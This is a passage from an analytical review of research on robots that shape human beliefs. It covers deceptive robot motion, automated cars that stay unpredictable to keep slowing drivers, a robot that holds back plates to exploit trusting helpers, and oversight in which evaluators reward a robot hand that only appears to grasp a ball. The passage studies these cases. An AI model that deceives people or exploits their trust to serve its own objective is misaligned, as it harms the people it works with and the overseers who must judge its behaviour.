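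This doesn't establish that the program's model of people's beliefs was accurate. Taking tests can improve learning on its own, and the full program also gave people extra practice on whatever they got wrong. A comparison group with the same amount of extra practice, chosen without the particle filter, would show how much the model contributed. People's ratings of their own understanding were similar in all three groups (p = .41), so asking them how well they understand a robot would not have revealed the difference.

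### Learning the update rule from data

All of these models assume a particular form of learning. Tian and colleagues instead estimate the update rule from recordings of people's actions. They write the person's estimate at time t as θ̂ₜ and look for the rule f and starting estimate θ̂₀ that make the recorded actions most probable:

maximize Σ log P(person's action at t | situation at t, θ̂ₜ)

where θ̂ₜ₊₁ = f(θ̂₀, the situations and actions so far)

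The sum covers every moment of every recording. The probability of an action grows exponentially with the reward the person expects from it, as in Baker and colleagues' model. The data don't include the person's estimate, so the method has to infer it from their actions.

Solving this directly is too expensive. Each time the estimate changes, so does the person's best plan, and the computer would have to solve a new planning problem at every moment for every rule it tries. Tian and colleagues simplify the problem by treating it as linear-quadratic, like the game in which a person and a robot push a table. The best action is then

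best action = −K(θ̂) × situation

where K is a set of numbers that a standard equation gives for any estimate. The person's actual actions follow a bell curve around this best action. For example, a person who thinks a robot arm is sluggish will give it stronger commands, so a strong command is evidence that they think so. The formula also allows the computer to calculate how a small change in the rule would affect the fit, which it needs to train a neural network to represent f.

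Tian and colleagues checked the method on simulated people, whose estimates they could read directly. Some of these people adjusted their estimates by a gradient rule, and others did so only when the change would be large enough. As the network fit their actions better, it also predicted their estimates better. A robot that used the learned rule taught them about as well as one given the true rule.

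In one simulation of the robot-arm task, the person's learning rule affected how long the teaching robot kept intervening. A person who ignores small discrepancies stops learning before their estimate is quite right, so the robot kept intervening with this person but stopped with the gradient learner. Tian and colleagues also simulated a Bayesian learner in tasks where a robot influenced which goal or style of movement the person preferred.

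In the experiment described earlier, real people gave a drifting robot arm better commands when it taught them, but they didn't report that the task had become easier (p = .689) or that they understood the arm better (p = .299). They had only about three minutes with each version, which may have been too little time to notice a difference.

These people were learning about the robot's physics, and the results may not carry over to learning its objective. Someone steering a drifting arm sees the error after every gesture and can correct it without thinking about its cause, whereas someone who sees one plate gets no such feedback and has to imagine what robots with other objectives would have done. The drifting arm also doesn't raise the question of trust. In Tian and colleagues' model, the person plans as if the robot exerted no force of its own, so they never consider whether it is trying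 to teach or mislead them.

Tian and colleagues also fitted one rule to everyone, although people may learn differently. A robot could instead try to identify its user's way of learning as they interact, an approach that *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) explores.

### Prior, update rule or noise?

Even a rule that predicts people's actions well may misrepresent what they believe. A person's action depends on what they believed at first, how much each observation changed that belief, and how consistently they act on it. An error in modeling one of these can offset an error in another. For instance, Tian and colleagues warn that if people plan short-sightedly, the network will adjust the learning rule to compensate, and a robot that relies on that rule may influence people in unintended ways.

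The plate example shows how complete the confusion can be. Suppose the odds that a person helps equal the odds they give to a high carrying cost, raised to the power k. When k is 1, a person who gives a high cost a probability of 0.75 helps three times in four. With a larger k, they act on their belief more consistently. The three people below also differ in how much weight they give each plate. A weight of 1 follows Bayes' rule, and a weight of 2 counts the same evidence twice.

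| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a high cost | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Weight given to each observation | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Consistency of action (k) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Belief after one single-plate trip | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Chance of helping at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of helping after one such trip | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance of helping after two such trips | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

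Only Ana updates correctly. Ben overreacts to the evidence but acts on his belief inconsistently, while Chloe underreacts but acts on hers more consistently. All three would remain equally likely to help however many trips they watched, so researchers could never tell who was updating correctly by recording more of the same behaviour.

An experimenter could separate the three by first measuring consistency on its own. If they told people the probability that a robot has a high carrying cost and recorded how often they helped it, they could calculate k without people having to learn from the robot's actions. For example, if Ben helped three times in four after hearing that the probability was 0.9, his k would be 0.5. The experimenter could then work out the prior from how often people help an unfamiliar robot before it has done anything, and the weight they put on the evidence from how much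 this changes after one plate.

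## Does trust survive repeated encounters and deception?

The volunteers in the pendulum study had only five trials with each robot. Someone who shares a road or a kitchen with a robot may meet it hundreds of times, and will sometimes find out afterwards what it was trying to do. A person who trusts the robot at first could become suspicious or stop reacting.

### Thirty-six encounters with one car

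In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb and colleagues had people drive a simulated car near an automated one. The automated car earned reward for slowing them down and lost reward for collisions. The drivers scored points for moving forward, staying on the road and not crashing. Every driver met the automated car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

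Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals, and the researchers measured how far they got along the road. The table compares the first and last encounters. Negative values mean people passed less often, or got less far, in the first encounter than in the last.

| Setting | Passing, online | Progress along the road, in person |
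|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < .001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < .05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < .001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < .05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = .248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < .001 |
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < .001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < .001 |

The car slowed people at first, but they soon learned to ignore or avoid it. In the online roundabout, however, people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The in-person drivers did improve at the roundabout, so they may have learned something about getting past the car that a choice between yielding and passing couldn't capture.

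People might also have got further because they were becoming better drivers. To rule this out, Sagheb and colleagues had participants practise without the automated car until they consistently reached expert-level scores. This controls for skill at handling their own car, but not at driving around another vehicle. The study could have measured the second skill with a comparison group that met a car not designed to slow them down. Steering skill can't explain the online results, because those participants only picked from a menu.

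### Why the trusting model counts as static

The automated car planned with a simple model of the person. In the notation used earlier, it solved

Car: uᵣ* = arg max Rᵣ(x₀, uᵣ, g(x₀, uᵣ))

Person: g(x₀, uᵣ) = arg max Rₕ(x₀, uᵣ, uₕ)

For each plan uᵣ, the car predicts the response that would give the person the highest reward, then chooses the plan whose predicted response is best for the car. The model assumes the person sees the whole plan in advance, so they have nothing to infer. The car treats every encounter as a new game, so it predicts the same response to a merge the twelfth time as the first.

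Sagheb and colleagues call such models static and include Losey and Sadigh's work among them, even though the trusting person's belief changes after every action. They count a model as static if the person's response follows a fixed pattern, even when the pattern includes something that changes, such as a belief or a driving style. For example, a trusting person who sees one plate on Monday concludes that carrying is costly for the robot, and helps. If they start Tuesday with the same prior and see one plate again, they draw the same conclusion and help again.

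Whether the label fits therefore depends on whether the person's belief carries over to the next day. If it does, the person in the earlier example starts Tuesday with a probability of 0.75 for a high carrying cost instead of 0.25, and may help before the robot has done anything. Losey and Sadigh model a single task, so they don't have to settle this. In one of their later experiments, Sagheb and colleagues treat the person's estimate of the robot's reward as the part of the response rule that changes. By that standard, a trusting model with a lasting belief isn't static, although the person would still always expect the robot to follow complete-information play.

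### What did the drivers learn?

Sagheb and colleagues recorded what drivers did but not what they believed, so their results fit more than one explanation. Drivers may have revised their view of the car's objective. For example, a driver who first thought the car needed their lane might later have realised that its objective was to slow them down, and that it would back off to avoid a crash. Or drivers may have passed more often because they noticed that passing earned more points, without thinking about the car's objective.

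Neither explanation requires a loss of trust in Losey and Sadigh's sense. A driver can take every merge at face value, conclude that the car likes slowing people down, and refuse to slow down. The car also wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The experiment is good evidence that people's responses change with experience, but it didn't test whether they come to suspect a robot of shaping their beliefs.

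Changing the setting could help separate the explanations. A driver who has worked out the car's objective on the highway should resist it at the intersection from the first encounter, while one who has learned only that passing pays off on the highway would have to learn again at the intersection. Participants drove the settings in different orders, so the data may already answer this, but Sagheb and colleagues don't report that comparison. A stronger test would be to tell half the drivers, after 12 encounters, that the car now earns reward for letting people through. Those who had been reasoning about its objective should change their behaviour at once.

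### A response rule that changes

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to let the robot's model of the person change at two speeds:

Person's action: uₕ = π(x, z)

Next strategy: z′ = gₛ(x, uᵣ, uₕ, z, φ)

Next response rule: φ′ = gₗ(x, uᵣ, uₕ, φ)

Here z is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and φ (phi) is the rule by which they change strategies. Static models keep φ constant or leave it out. The robot can observe the situation x but has to infer z and φ from what the person does.

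In one of their simulations, a driver normally waits to see what the automated car does. If the car has merged in front of the driver in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver starts moving first, then goes back to waiting after a crash. Over 100 encounters, a car that allowed for this change had fewer collisions than one with the static model, and slowed the driver more (both p < .001).

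Two studies tested the idea with people. In the first, 11 participants repeatedly walked across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone crossed their path. Each participant encountered each of two drones 25 times. One drone used the static model and always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The other received extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its objective, and switched at random between backing off early and backing off late. The static drone spent significantly more time reversing (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001), which Sagheb and colleagues take as a sign that people yielded less to it.

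That measure depends partly on the drone's own rule for backing off, so the difference may not come entirely from people's behaviour. The test also implies 328 pairs of encounters, but 11 people with 25 encounters per drone would give only 275. The static drone reversed more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (t(10) = −1.45, p = .09, apparently from a one-sided test), so it didn't clearly lose influence over time.

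The driving study is stronger. Twenty people met each of three versions of the automated car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the static model, another added random noise to the static car's actions, and the third used the changing model. All three slowed people at first. By the end, drivers had found ways around the static and noisy cars, but the car with the changing model still slowed them on the highway and crossed in front of them at the intersection. Over all the encounters, drivers made less progress with it than with either of the others (p < .001 in both settings).

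Drivers also found the third car harder to predict than the static one (p < .05) or the noisy one (p < .001), and felt that they changed their own driving more. The comparison with the noisy car suggests that small random movements aren't enough to keep a car hard to predict. A robot that stays hard to predict may keep its influence by preventing people from learning its objective, though people may trust it less, as Mun and colleagues found.

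### Movements designed to mislead

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied deliberate deception in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) and extended the work to repeated encounters in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015). Their robot reaches for one of several objects while trying to make an observer think it will reach for another.

First, six people were asked to design misleading paths for a simple character on a screen. In 67% of the designs, the character made an exaggerated move towards the wrong object before turning to the right one. Only about 5% kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible. An exaggerated move works only on someone who takes it at face value, so most of these designers apparently expected a trusting audience.

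The robot's misleading paths mostly fooled observers. They judged its goal less accurately when it followed a misleading path than when it moved normally, and the exaggerated path misled them most. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* offers a further sign that people really are fooled. It reports an experiment in which 240 people gave a first and a second guess about which of four possible destinations was the true one. With the most misleading path, counting the second guess made little difference to accuracy, so the true destination wasn't usually people's second choice either.

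People reacted differently when the robot finally turned towards its real goal. Dragan and colleagues found that deception could harm trust, especially when people thought it was intentional. But some people didn't believe a robot could deceive anyone on purpose, so they explained away the movement and kept the trusting assumption despite direct evidence against it. In Bayesian terms, they gave deliberate deception a prior close to zero, so almost any other explanation, such as a clumsy arm, remained more probable.

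Exaggeration was the best strategy for a single encounter, but it stopped working when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly.

### What does a warning change?

A warning should make people less willing to take a movement at face value, but how they should interpret it instead depends on how often they think the robot deceives. Suppose a robot arm can reach for a left or a right bottle, and an observer thinks both are equally likely. An honest arm curves towards the bottle it wants eight times in ten, and a deceptive one curves towards the other bottle eight times in ten. If the observer thinks that the arm is deceptive with probability w, then after seeing it curve left,

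P(left bottle) = 0.8 − 0.6w

| Chance that the arm is deceptive | Probability that it wants the left bottle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

An observer who is sure the arm is deceptive learns as much as one who is sure it is honest, because the first can reverse the conclusion. This may be why a repeated exaggeration fails. The observer learns least when honesty and deception are equally likely.

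*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* tested the effect of a warning by giving it to only some participants. Each participant saw a team of agents follow either misleading paths or ordinary ones. The score combined accuracy with confidence on a five-point scale, so a confident mistake lowered it most.

The warning had no consistent effect on scores, although the researchers had expected warned participants to second-guess themselves and so be harder to deceive. Misleading paths lowered the scores of both warned and unwarned participants, particularly in the earlier stages, and exaggeration lowered them more than ambiguity did.

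The calculation above suggests why a warning may have so little effect. People learn from it that a path might be misleading, but not whether this one is. Someone who takes the warning to mean a one-in-ten chance of deception would lower their estimate only from 0.80 to 0.74. Each combination of path and warning had about 40 participants, too few to detect such a small change reliably. The result is weak evidence that people ignore warnings, but it counts against the idea that a general warning is enough to protect them.

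Participants also favored nearby goals, an error unrelated to deception. They scored higher when the true goals were closer to the starting point, even on ordinary paths. The pattern remained when the researchers repeated the experiment with mirrored paths and 315 participants, so it wasn't a preference for one side of the screen. A robot's designer could mistake this error for trust if the decoy was closer than the real goal.

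### Twenty rounds of guessing

*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021) studied people over more encounters. Sixty students watched a simulated robot approach one of two targets 20 times, and moved a slider towards the target they expected it to reach. For half of them, a program varied the misleading paths and sometimes sent the robot straight to its target, so that no pattern was easy to learn. The other half saw paths chosen at random from the same basic strategies.

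The error score is the slider's average distance from the true target. It is 0 for someone who is right throughout, 1 for someone who is wrong throughout, and 0.5 for someone who leaves the slider in the middle. With the adaptive program, the average error was 0.57 in the first round, significantly above 0.5 (p = .0066). In the other 19 rounds it stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 and never differed significantly from 0.5. A standard correction for running 20 tests raises the first-round p-value to about .13.

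Ayub and colleagues conclude that their robot kept deceiving people, because their definition of deception includes leaving someone uncertain. But an average near 0.5 doesn't show whether people were uncertain or trusting. Someone who took every path at face value would do badly when the robot exaggerated and well when it went straight, which could also average about 0.5.

The comparison group is more informative. From the fifth round on, people who saw the random sequence made significantly smaller errors than those with the adaptive program. Practice would have made little difference with either program if everyone had taken every path at face value, so some people must have learned from earlier rounds, as the players in Hedden and Zhang's game did when they watched an opponent's choices.

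After the last round, the people who had faced the adaptive program rated the robot from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 6.805 |
| Entertainment | 6.077 |
| Deception | 4.808 |
| Trust | 2.249 |

They all said the robot's movements were intentional. This differs from the reaction of the people who couldn't believe a robot had deceived them, perhaps because 20 rounds with a changing strategy made the movements hard to explain as accidents. The ratings have no baseline, because the other group didn't give any and nobody rated an honest robot. The averages are also impossible if 30 people each gave a whole number, so some answers may be missing.

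### Less trust in a robot that people understand

A person can give a robot a low trust rating because it misled them, or because they understand it and don't like what it does. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, studied a deception that most people would recognise as a joke. Their robot imitates street vendors who offer a customer an ice cream cone and pull it away several times before handing it over. Each of 90 people took part in one ordinary and one playful handover, in random order, with no warning of the trick.

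The table shows how ratings on seven-point scales differed between the handovers. Partial eta squared measures effect size, and values above 0.14 count as large.

| Rating | With the playful handover | F(1, 87) | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 70.75 | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 63.59 | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 5.82 | 0.06 |
| Reliability | Lower | 87.25 | 0.50 |
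| Transparency | Lower | 47.84 | 0.36 |
| Benevolence | Lower | 31.93 | 0.27 |
| Ethics | Lower | 14.77 | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 86.29 | 0.50 |

All the differences are significant at p < .001 except competence, which is significant at p < .05. Halving or doubling the length of the routine did not significantly change the ratings. People felt about equally safe whether or not they managed to take the cone (t(88) = 0.75), so the trick probably lowered perceived safety, rather than failing to get the cone.

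Competence and reliability are both parts of trust on the questionnaire that Kim and colleagues used, but their ratings moved in opposite directions. People apparently thought the robot was good at what it was doing but couldn't be counted on to hand them a cone. Someone who realizes the robot is joking understands its objective, and would still be right to call it unreliable. A fall in rated trust is therefore poor evidence that people have misread a robot's goal, or that they will read its next movement more carefully.

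The ratings come from a single playful encounter, and people may enjoy the joke less when it is repeated. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2024), calls for more research on when deception might be beneficial. To find out how deception affects the trusting assumption, researchers would also have to ask people what they expect the robot to do next.

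### Finding out what the robot wanted

In the experiments with misleading paths, the robot eventually reaches its real goal, and anyone who sees this can compare it with what they expected. Drivers who try to pass the automated car also find out whether it gives way, but the person who takes over at the dinner table gets no such correction.

Suppose this person starts with the usual prior of 0.25 for a high carrying cost, and a probability of 0.05 that the robot holds plates back to get help. A robot that holds back brings one plate nine times in ten, whatever its carrying cost. After one evening with a single plate, the probability that the robot holds back rises to 0.14. After a second such evening it is 0.17, and it never goes above 0.18 however many more there are, because an honest robot with a high carrying cost is just as likely to bring one plate.

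Suppose that after the second evening, the person sees the robot carry two plates when it thinks nobody is there to help. With no one to influence, a robot for which carrying takes little effort does this nine times in ten, and one for which it takes a lot does it one time in ten. The probability that the robot holds back rises from 0.17 to 0.53. The person learns more from this one observation than from years of dinners. Repeated encounters undermine trust mainly when they reveal something that the robot's usual behaviour hides.

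### When a mistake is expensive

People can test their suspicions cheaply in a simulator, where the worst outcome is a crash on a screen. Suppose that passing an automated car safely is worth 10 points more than yielding, and a crash is worth 100 points less. A driver should try to pass if the probability p that the car gives way satisfies

10p > 100 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 0.91. A driver who is 95% sure that the car is bluffing will pass it. If a crash costs 10,000 points instead, p has to be above 0.999, and the same driver will yield.

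A robot's influence could therefore last much longer on a real road than it did in these experiments, even if people recognize the deception just as quickly. Drivers who keep yielding may have long since stopped believing that the car needs their lane. They would rarely find out whether they were right, because they would have to risk a crash to see whether the car would yield. High stakes could also make people more suspicious, since they have more to gain from thinking carefully about what a robot is doing, but none of these studies varied the stakes. To find out whether trust had survived, an experimenter would have to ask drivers what they thought the car would do if they refused to yield.

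## Which model should a designer use when people's reasoning is unknown?

A designer has to choose a robot's model of people before the robot interacts with anyone, and existing experiments don't show what share of people are trusting. The designer can still work out how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The cost of a wrong guess

In the plate game with the Boltzmann prior, the best plan for a robot with θᵣ = 0.2 depends on whether the person is trusting or rational. The table adds a case that Losey and Sadigh don't list, in which the robot plans for a trusting person but the person is rational. The payoffs for that case follow from the rules of the game.

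| Robot's plan | If the person is trusting | If the person is rational |
|---|---|---|
| One plate, then none | Robot 2.8, person 2 | Robot 0.8, person 1 |
| Two plates in each round | Robot 2.4, person 4 | Robot 2.4, person 4 |

The rational person stays seated, so only one plate reaches the table. Counting on trust therefore gains the robot 0.4 if it is right about the person and loses it 1.6 if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the person is trusting, the robot should count on trust when

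2.8p + 0.8(1 − p) > 2.4

which means that p has to be above 0.8. For any robot that gains by imitation, the threshold is (3 − 7θᵣ)/2. A robot with a cost of 0.3 needs a probability of only 0.45, because carrying everything itself is a worse alternative.

The robot loses so much partly because both players act at the same time in the second round. If the robot could wait to see whether the person gets up, it could bring two plates when they don't, and earn 2.0 instead of 0.8. The threshold would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5, so a robot needs less certainty about people if it can change its plan halfway through.

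So far, this counts only the robot's reward. Even when the plan works, the robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2. Suppose the designer adds the person's reward to the robot's, multiplied by a weight w. If everyone were trusting, holding back would be better only if

2.8 + 2w > 2.4 + 4w

so w would have to be below 0.2. A designer who gives the person's reward more than a fifth of the weight of the robot's should have the robot carry the plates, and doesn't need to know how people reason.

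### People who don't learn

Losey and Sadigh ran a similar check on the robot that pulls a table away from its goal. They paired it with simulated people who either never revise their guess about θᵣ or expect the robot's latest push to continue. The robot wrongly assumed that these people were trusting and that they learned at a rate of 5, 10 or 20. When the person didn't learn, the robot could do worse than the conservative and optimistic robots, because it had moved the table the wrong way without changing the person's guess.

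This mistake did less harm when the robot assumed a higher learning rate. Suppose the robot is trying to raise the person's guess by 4, and assumes that each half-second of pulling raises it by a fifth of the learning rate. At a rate of 5 it plans to pull for two seconds, and at a rate of 20 for half a second. If the person learns nothing, the robot wastes a quarter as much time at the higher rate. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend that a robot start by assuming people learn fast when it is unsure whether they trust it.

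This works because the robot can shorten its pull, but in the plate game it can't hold back less than one plate. In the block-moving task that Sagheb and colleagues studied, the advice would have the opposite effect, since a capable robot there has more reason to reveal its type if it thinks its partner learns fast. The advice may not help with suspicious people either. They may learn quickly from a backward pull but conclude that the robot is trying to get them to work.

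### Is the person teaching or just acting?

When a robot is instead learning an objective from a person, it needs a model of how that person chooses actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* person, who simply pursues the objective, from a *pedagogic* one, who picks actions that will teach it to a literal robot. A literal robot, as in the soup example, assumes that the person isn't teaching, while a pedagogic robot assumes that they are.

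In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement. Suppose walking on the grass is allowed in three places out of four. A literal robot that sees someone on the pavement puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0.6, so it guesses that grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot that sees the same thing is certain that grass isn't allowed. The table shows how often each robot would guess correctly.

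| Person | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 75% | 100% |
| Literal | 75% | 62.5% |

Milli and Dragan prove that a similar ranking holds in every game where the person and the robot share one payoff. If U is that payoff, with the person's type written first, then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot's behaviour is the best reply to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot's behaviour is the best reply to a literal person. The person doesn't have to be perfectly rational, as long as teaching never makes things worse.

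A literal robot that is wrong about the person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot that is wrong. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption may be safer, but the proof doesn't show that a designer should choose it. In the grass example, the literal robot does 25 percentage points worse than the pedagogic robot when the person is pedagogic, while the pedagogic robot does 12.5 points worse than the literal robot when the person is literal. The pedagogic robot is therefore the better choice in this example if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

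### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, each of which was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so the robot had to choose among eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that an observer would watch their route and apply what it showed to another grid, and that they would receive the observer's points as a bonus. People in the second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

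As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot also did worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, although this difference was not significant. According to the ranking, it should have done at least as well.

One reason is that people who try to teach don't all teach the way the pedagogic model predicts. It fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot at 90%, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways the mixture doesn't capture.

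A mixture of the two models predicted people's moves far better than either alone, but giving it to the pedagogic robot didn't improve the robot's guesses about their objectives. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring objectives, using a small example in which a robot sees nine actions by people with objective A or B.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
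|---|---|---|---|
| People with objective A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with objective B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An accurate model says that people with either objective choose action 2 a third of the time. A less accurate one says that people with objective B choose it two-thirds of the time. The accurate model makes the nine actions four times as probable. But if the robot starts by treating A and B as equally likely, the accurate model tells it nothing when it sees action 2, whereas the other model favours B, which is right in two cases out of three. The probability of getting all nine objectives right, if the robot guesses each in proportion to its belief, is 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the other. (Milli and Dragan print an exponent of 3 where it should be 2, which would reverse the result.)

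In this example, the inaccurate model does better only because the prior is also wrong. The prior gives B a probability of one-half, but B accounts for six of the nine cases. With a prior of two-thirds for B, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. A designer who fits a model of people to their actions should therefore also check the prior and test how well the robot infers objectives.

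### Does the literal assumption protect a robot with its own objective?

Milli and Dragan's proof does not depend on which player has the hidden information. In a team with a shared reward, it also applies to a robot that has to guess how its partner will interpret its actions. The partner may be trusting, or may have adapted to a robot that plans for trusting people. A robot that wrongly assumes a trusting partner earns at least as much reward as one that wrongly assumes an adapted partner.

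The proof doesn't apply to the plates example, because the robot and the person have different rewards. Its middle step requires that the players' common payoff doesn't fall when one adapts to the other. When the robot starts planning around a trusting person, its reward rises but the person's falls. The robot's safer plan here is the one for the rational person, which guarantees it a reward of 2.4. So assuming the simpler model of the person isn't always safer.

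### Working out how each person learns

A robot can also start with several models of the person and learn which one fits. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley apply this to robots that learn and robots that teach. The learning robot sorts screws into short and long after a person points to one short screw. Some people point to the longest short screw, which shows where the boundary is, and others point to any short screw. The robot updates its beliefs about the boundary, θ, and the person's teaching strategy, φ, together:

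P(θ, φ | action) ∝ P(action | θ, φ) × P(θ, φ)

In one simulation, 90% of people pointed to a screw near the boundary, but the robot's prior treated the two strategies as equally common. A robot that averaged over the strategies without updating this prior did worse than one that assumed everyone pointed near the boundary. A robot that updated the prior eventually sorted the screws as well as one that was given each person's strategy.

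The teaching robot shows people whether it is moving towards a cup or a plate. It can move directly, exaggerate slightly or exaggerate fully. One kind of learner learns most from exaggeration, and the other learns more from a direct path. The table shows the probability that each learner gives the correct goal after seeing one movement. These probabilities follow from the likelihoods that Losey and O'Malley assign to the learners, with the added assumptions that each learner starts at 50–50 between the two goals and considers all movements that would suggest the wrong goal equally likely.

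| Movement | Learns from exaggeration | Learns from direct paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Slightly exaggerated | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Fully exaggerated | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If both kinds of learner are equally common, slight exaggeration is the best first move, and the simulated robot chose it. The person then tells the robot how confident they are. If they answer 0.86, they are someone who learns from exaggeration, so the robot exaggerates fully from then on. If they answer 0.67, it switches to direct paths. In the simulations, this robot taught people faster than robots with a fixed strategy. Even when it started with a wrong estimate of how common each kind of learner was, after about five movements it taught as well as a robot that knew how each person learned.

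The robot can also choose a movement partly to find out which kind of learner the person is. Full exaggeration is slightly worse for teaching, but it separates the two learners' answers by 0.30 instead of 0.19. The larger gap matters when people's answers are noisy, as they usually would be outside a simulation.

All of these results come from simulated people. Most followed one of the strategies the robot was considering, and in the teaching example they reported their exact beliefs. When Losey and O'Malley added noise that the learning robot's model didn't include, it estimated people's teaching strategies less accurately but still chose actions about as well as a robot given those strategies. Milli and Dragan's real teachers were less predictable than the simulated ones. Losey and O'Malley also assume that the robot's behaviour doesn't change how a person learns. This may not hold for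 long, since drivers adapted to an automated car. They suggest giving older evidence less weight to allow for such changes.

At the dinner table, a robot could use the same approach to find out whom it can exploit. Suppose it will share n dinners with a person whose reasoning never changes and who starts each dinner with the same prior. It brings one plate at the first dinner, then continues only if the person helps. Compared with always carrying the plates, this pays off for the robot when

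n > 4(1 − p) / p

With one dinner, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.8. With five dinners, the robot should try it even if it thinks the person is only 50% likely to be trusting. A trusting person loses 2 at every dinner. A better model of the person makes this robot better at pursuing its own objective, so the designer still has to decide how much the person's reward should count.

### A model that is rich enough

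The methods above work best when the robot's list of models includes something close to the truth. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, look for a weaker requirement. In their setting, the hidden objective is the person's instead of the robot's, and an AI system has to infer it from the person's scores of its behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs. In an early experiment that they cite, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the system knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could infer that they approved of grasping.

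In Lang and Forré's theory, evaluators judge behaviour by its *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let λ(ξ) be the list of features that are really present in the behaviour ξ, and ε(o) the features that an evaluator believes are present after seeing an observation o. If v is the list of weights they put on the features, then

true value of the behaviour = v · λ(ξ)

evaluator's score = v · ε(o)

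A *belief model* consists of a set of features, the functions λ and ε, and a set V of weights that the evaluator might have. A second model, marked with hats, *covers* the first if for every v in V there is a v̂ in V̂ such that

v̂ · λ̂(ξ) = v · λ(ξ) for every behaviour ξ

v̂ · ε̂(o) = v · ε(o) for every observation o

The covering model can use different features from the evaluator's, but it must be able to reproduce both the true values and the evaluator's scores with the same weights.

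Suppose an evaluator scores a robot that sets the table. They think in terms of usable plates and give 3 points for each one. The designer doesn't know this and builds a model with two features, the number of plates and the number of chipped plates. This model covers the evaluator's, because the number of usable plates is the number of plates minus the number of chipped ones. The designer also knows that the evaluator can't see chips on the underside of a plate.

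| Dinner | Plates | Chipped plates | Chips the evaluator sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The system infers from dinner A that a plate is worth 3 points, and from dinner B that a chip subtracts 3. It can then work out that dinner C was really worth 3, although the evaluator gave it 6. A system that ignored the evaluator's beliefs would explain the scores by the chips that were really there. Its best fit would be a penalty of only 1.5 per chip, halfway between the penalties implied by dinners B and C.

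### What covering guarantees

A model can cover the evaluator's model and still not determine what the evaluator wants. Without dinner B, for example, the system would have no evidence about how much the evaluator minds chips, and a reward for chipped plates would fit the scores as well as a penalty. Lang and Forré call a model *complete* if any two sets of permitted weights that give the same scores also give the same true values. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the evaluator's model, any permitted weights that match the scores also give the correct value of every possible behaviour. The system can then recover what the evaluator wants without knowing which features they think in.

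In one example, an evaluator reviews code and misses a security flaw. If they never notice this kind of flaw in any of the code they review, the system may infer an objective that rewards it. Adding one piece of code in which they spot the flaw solves the problem, even though they still miss it in the original code. Evaluators therefore need to catch each kind of flaw sometimes, but not every time.

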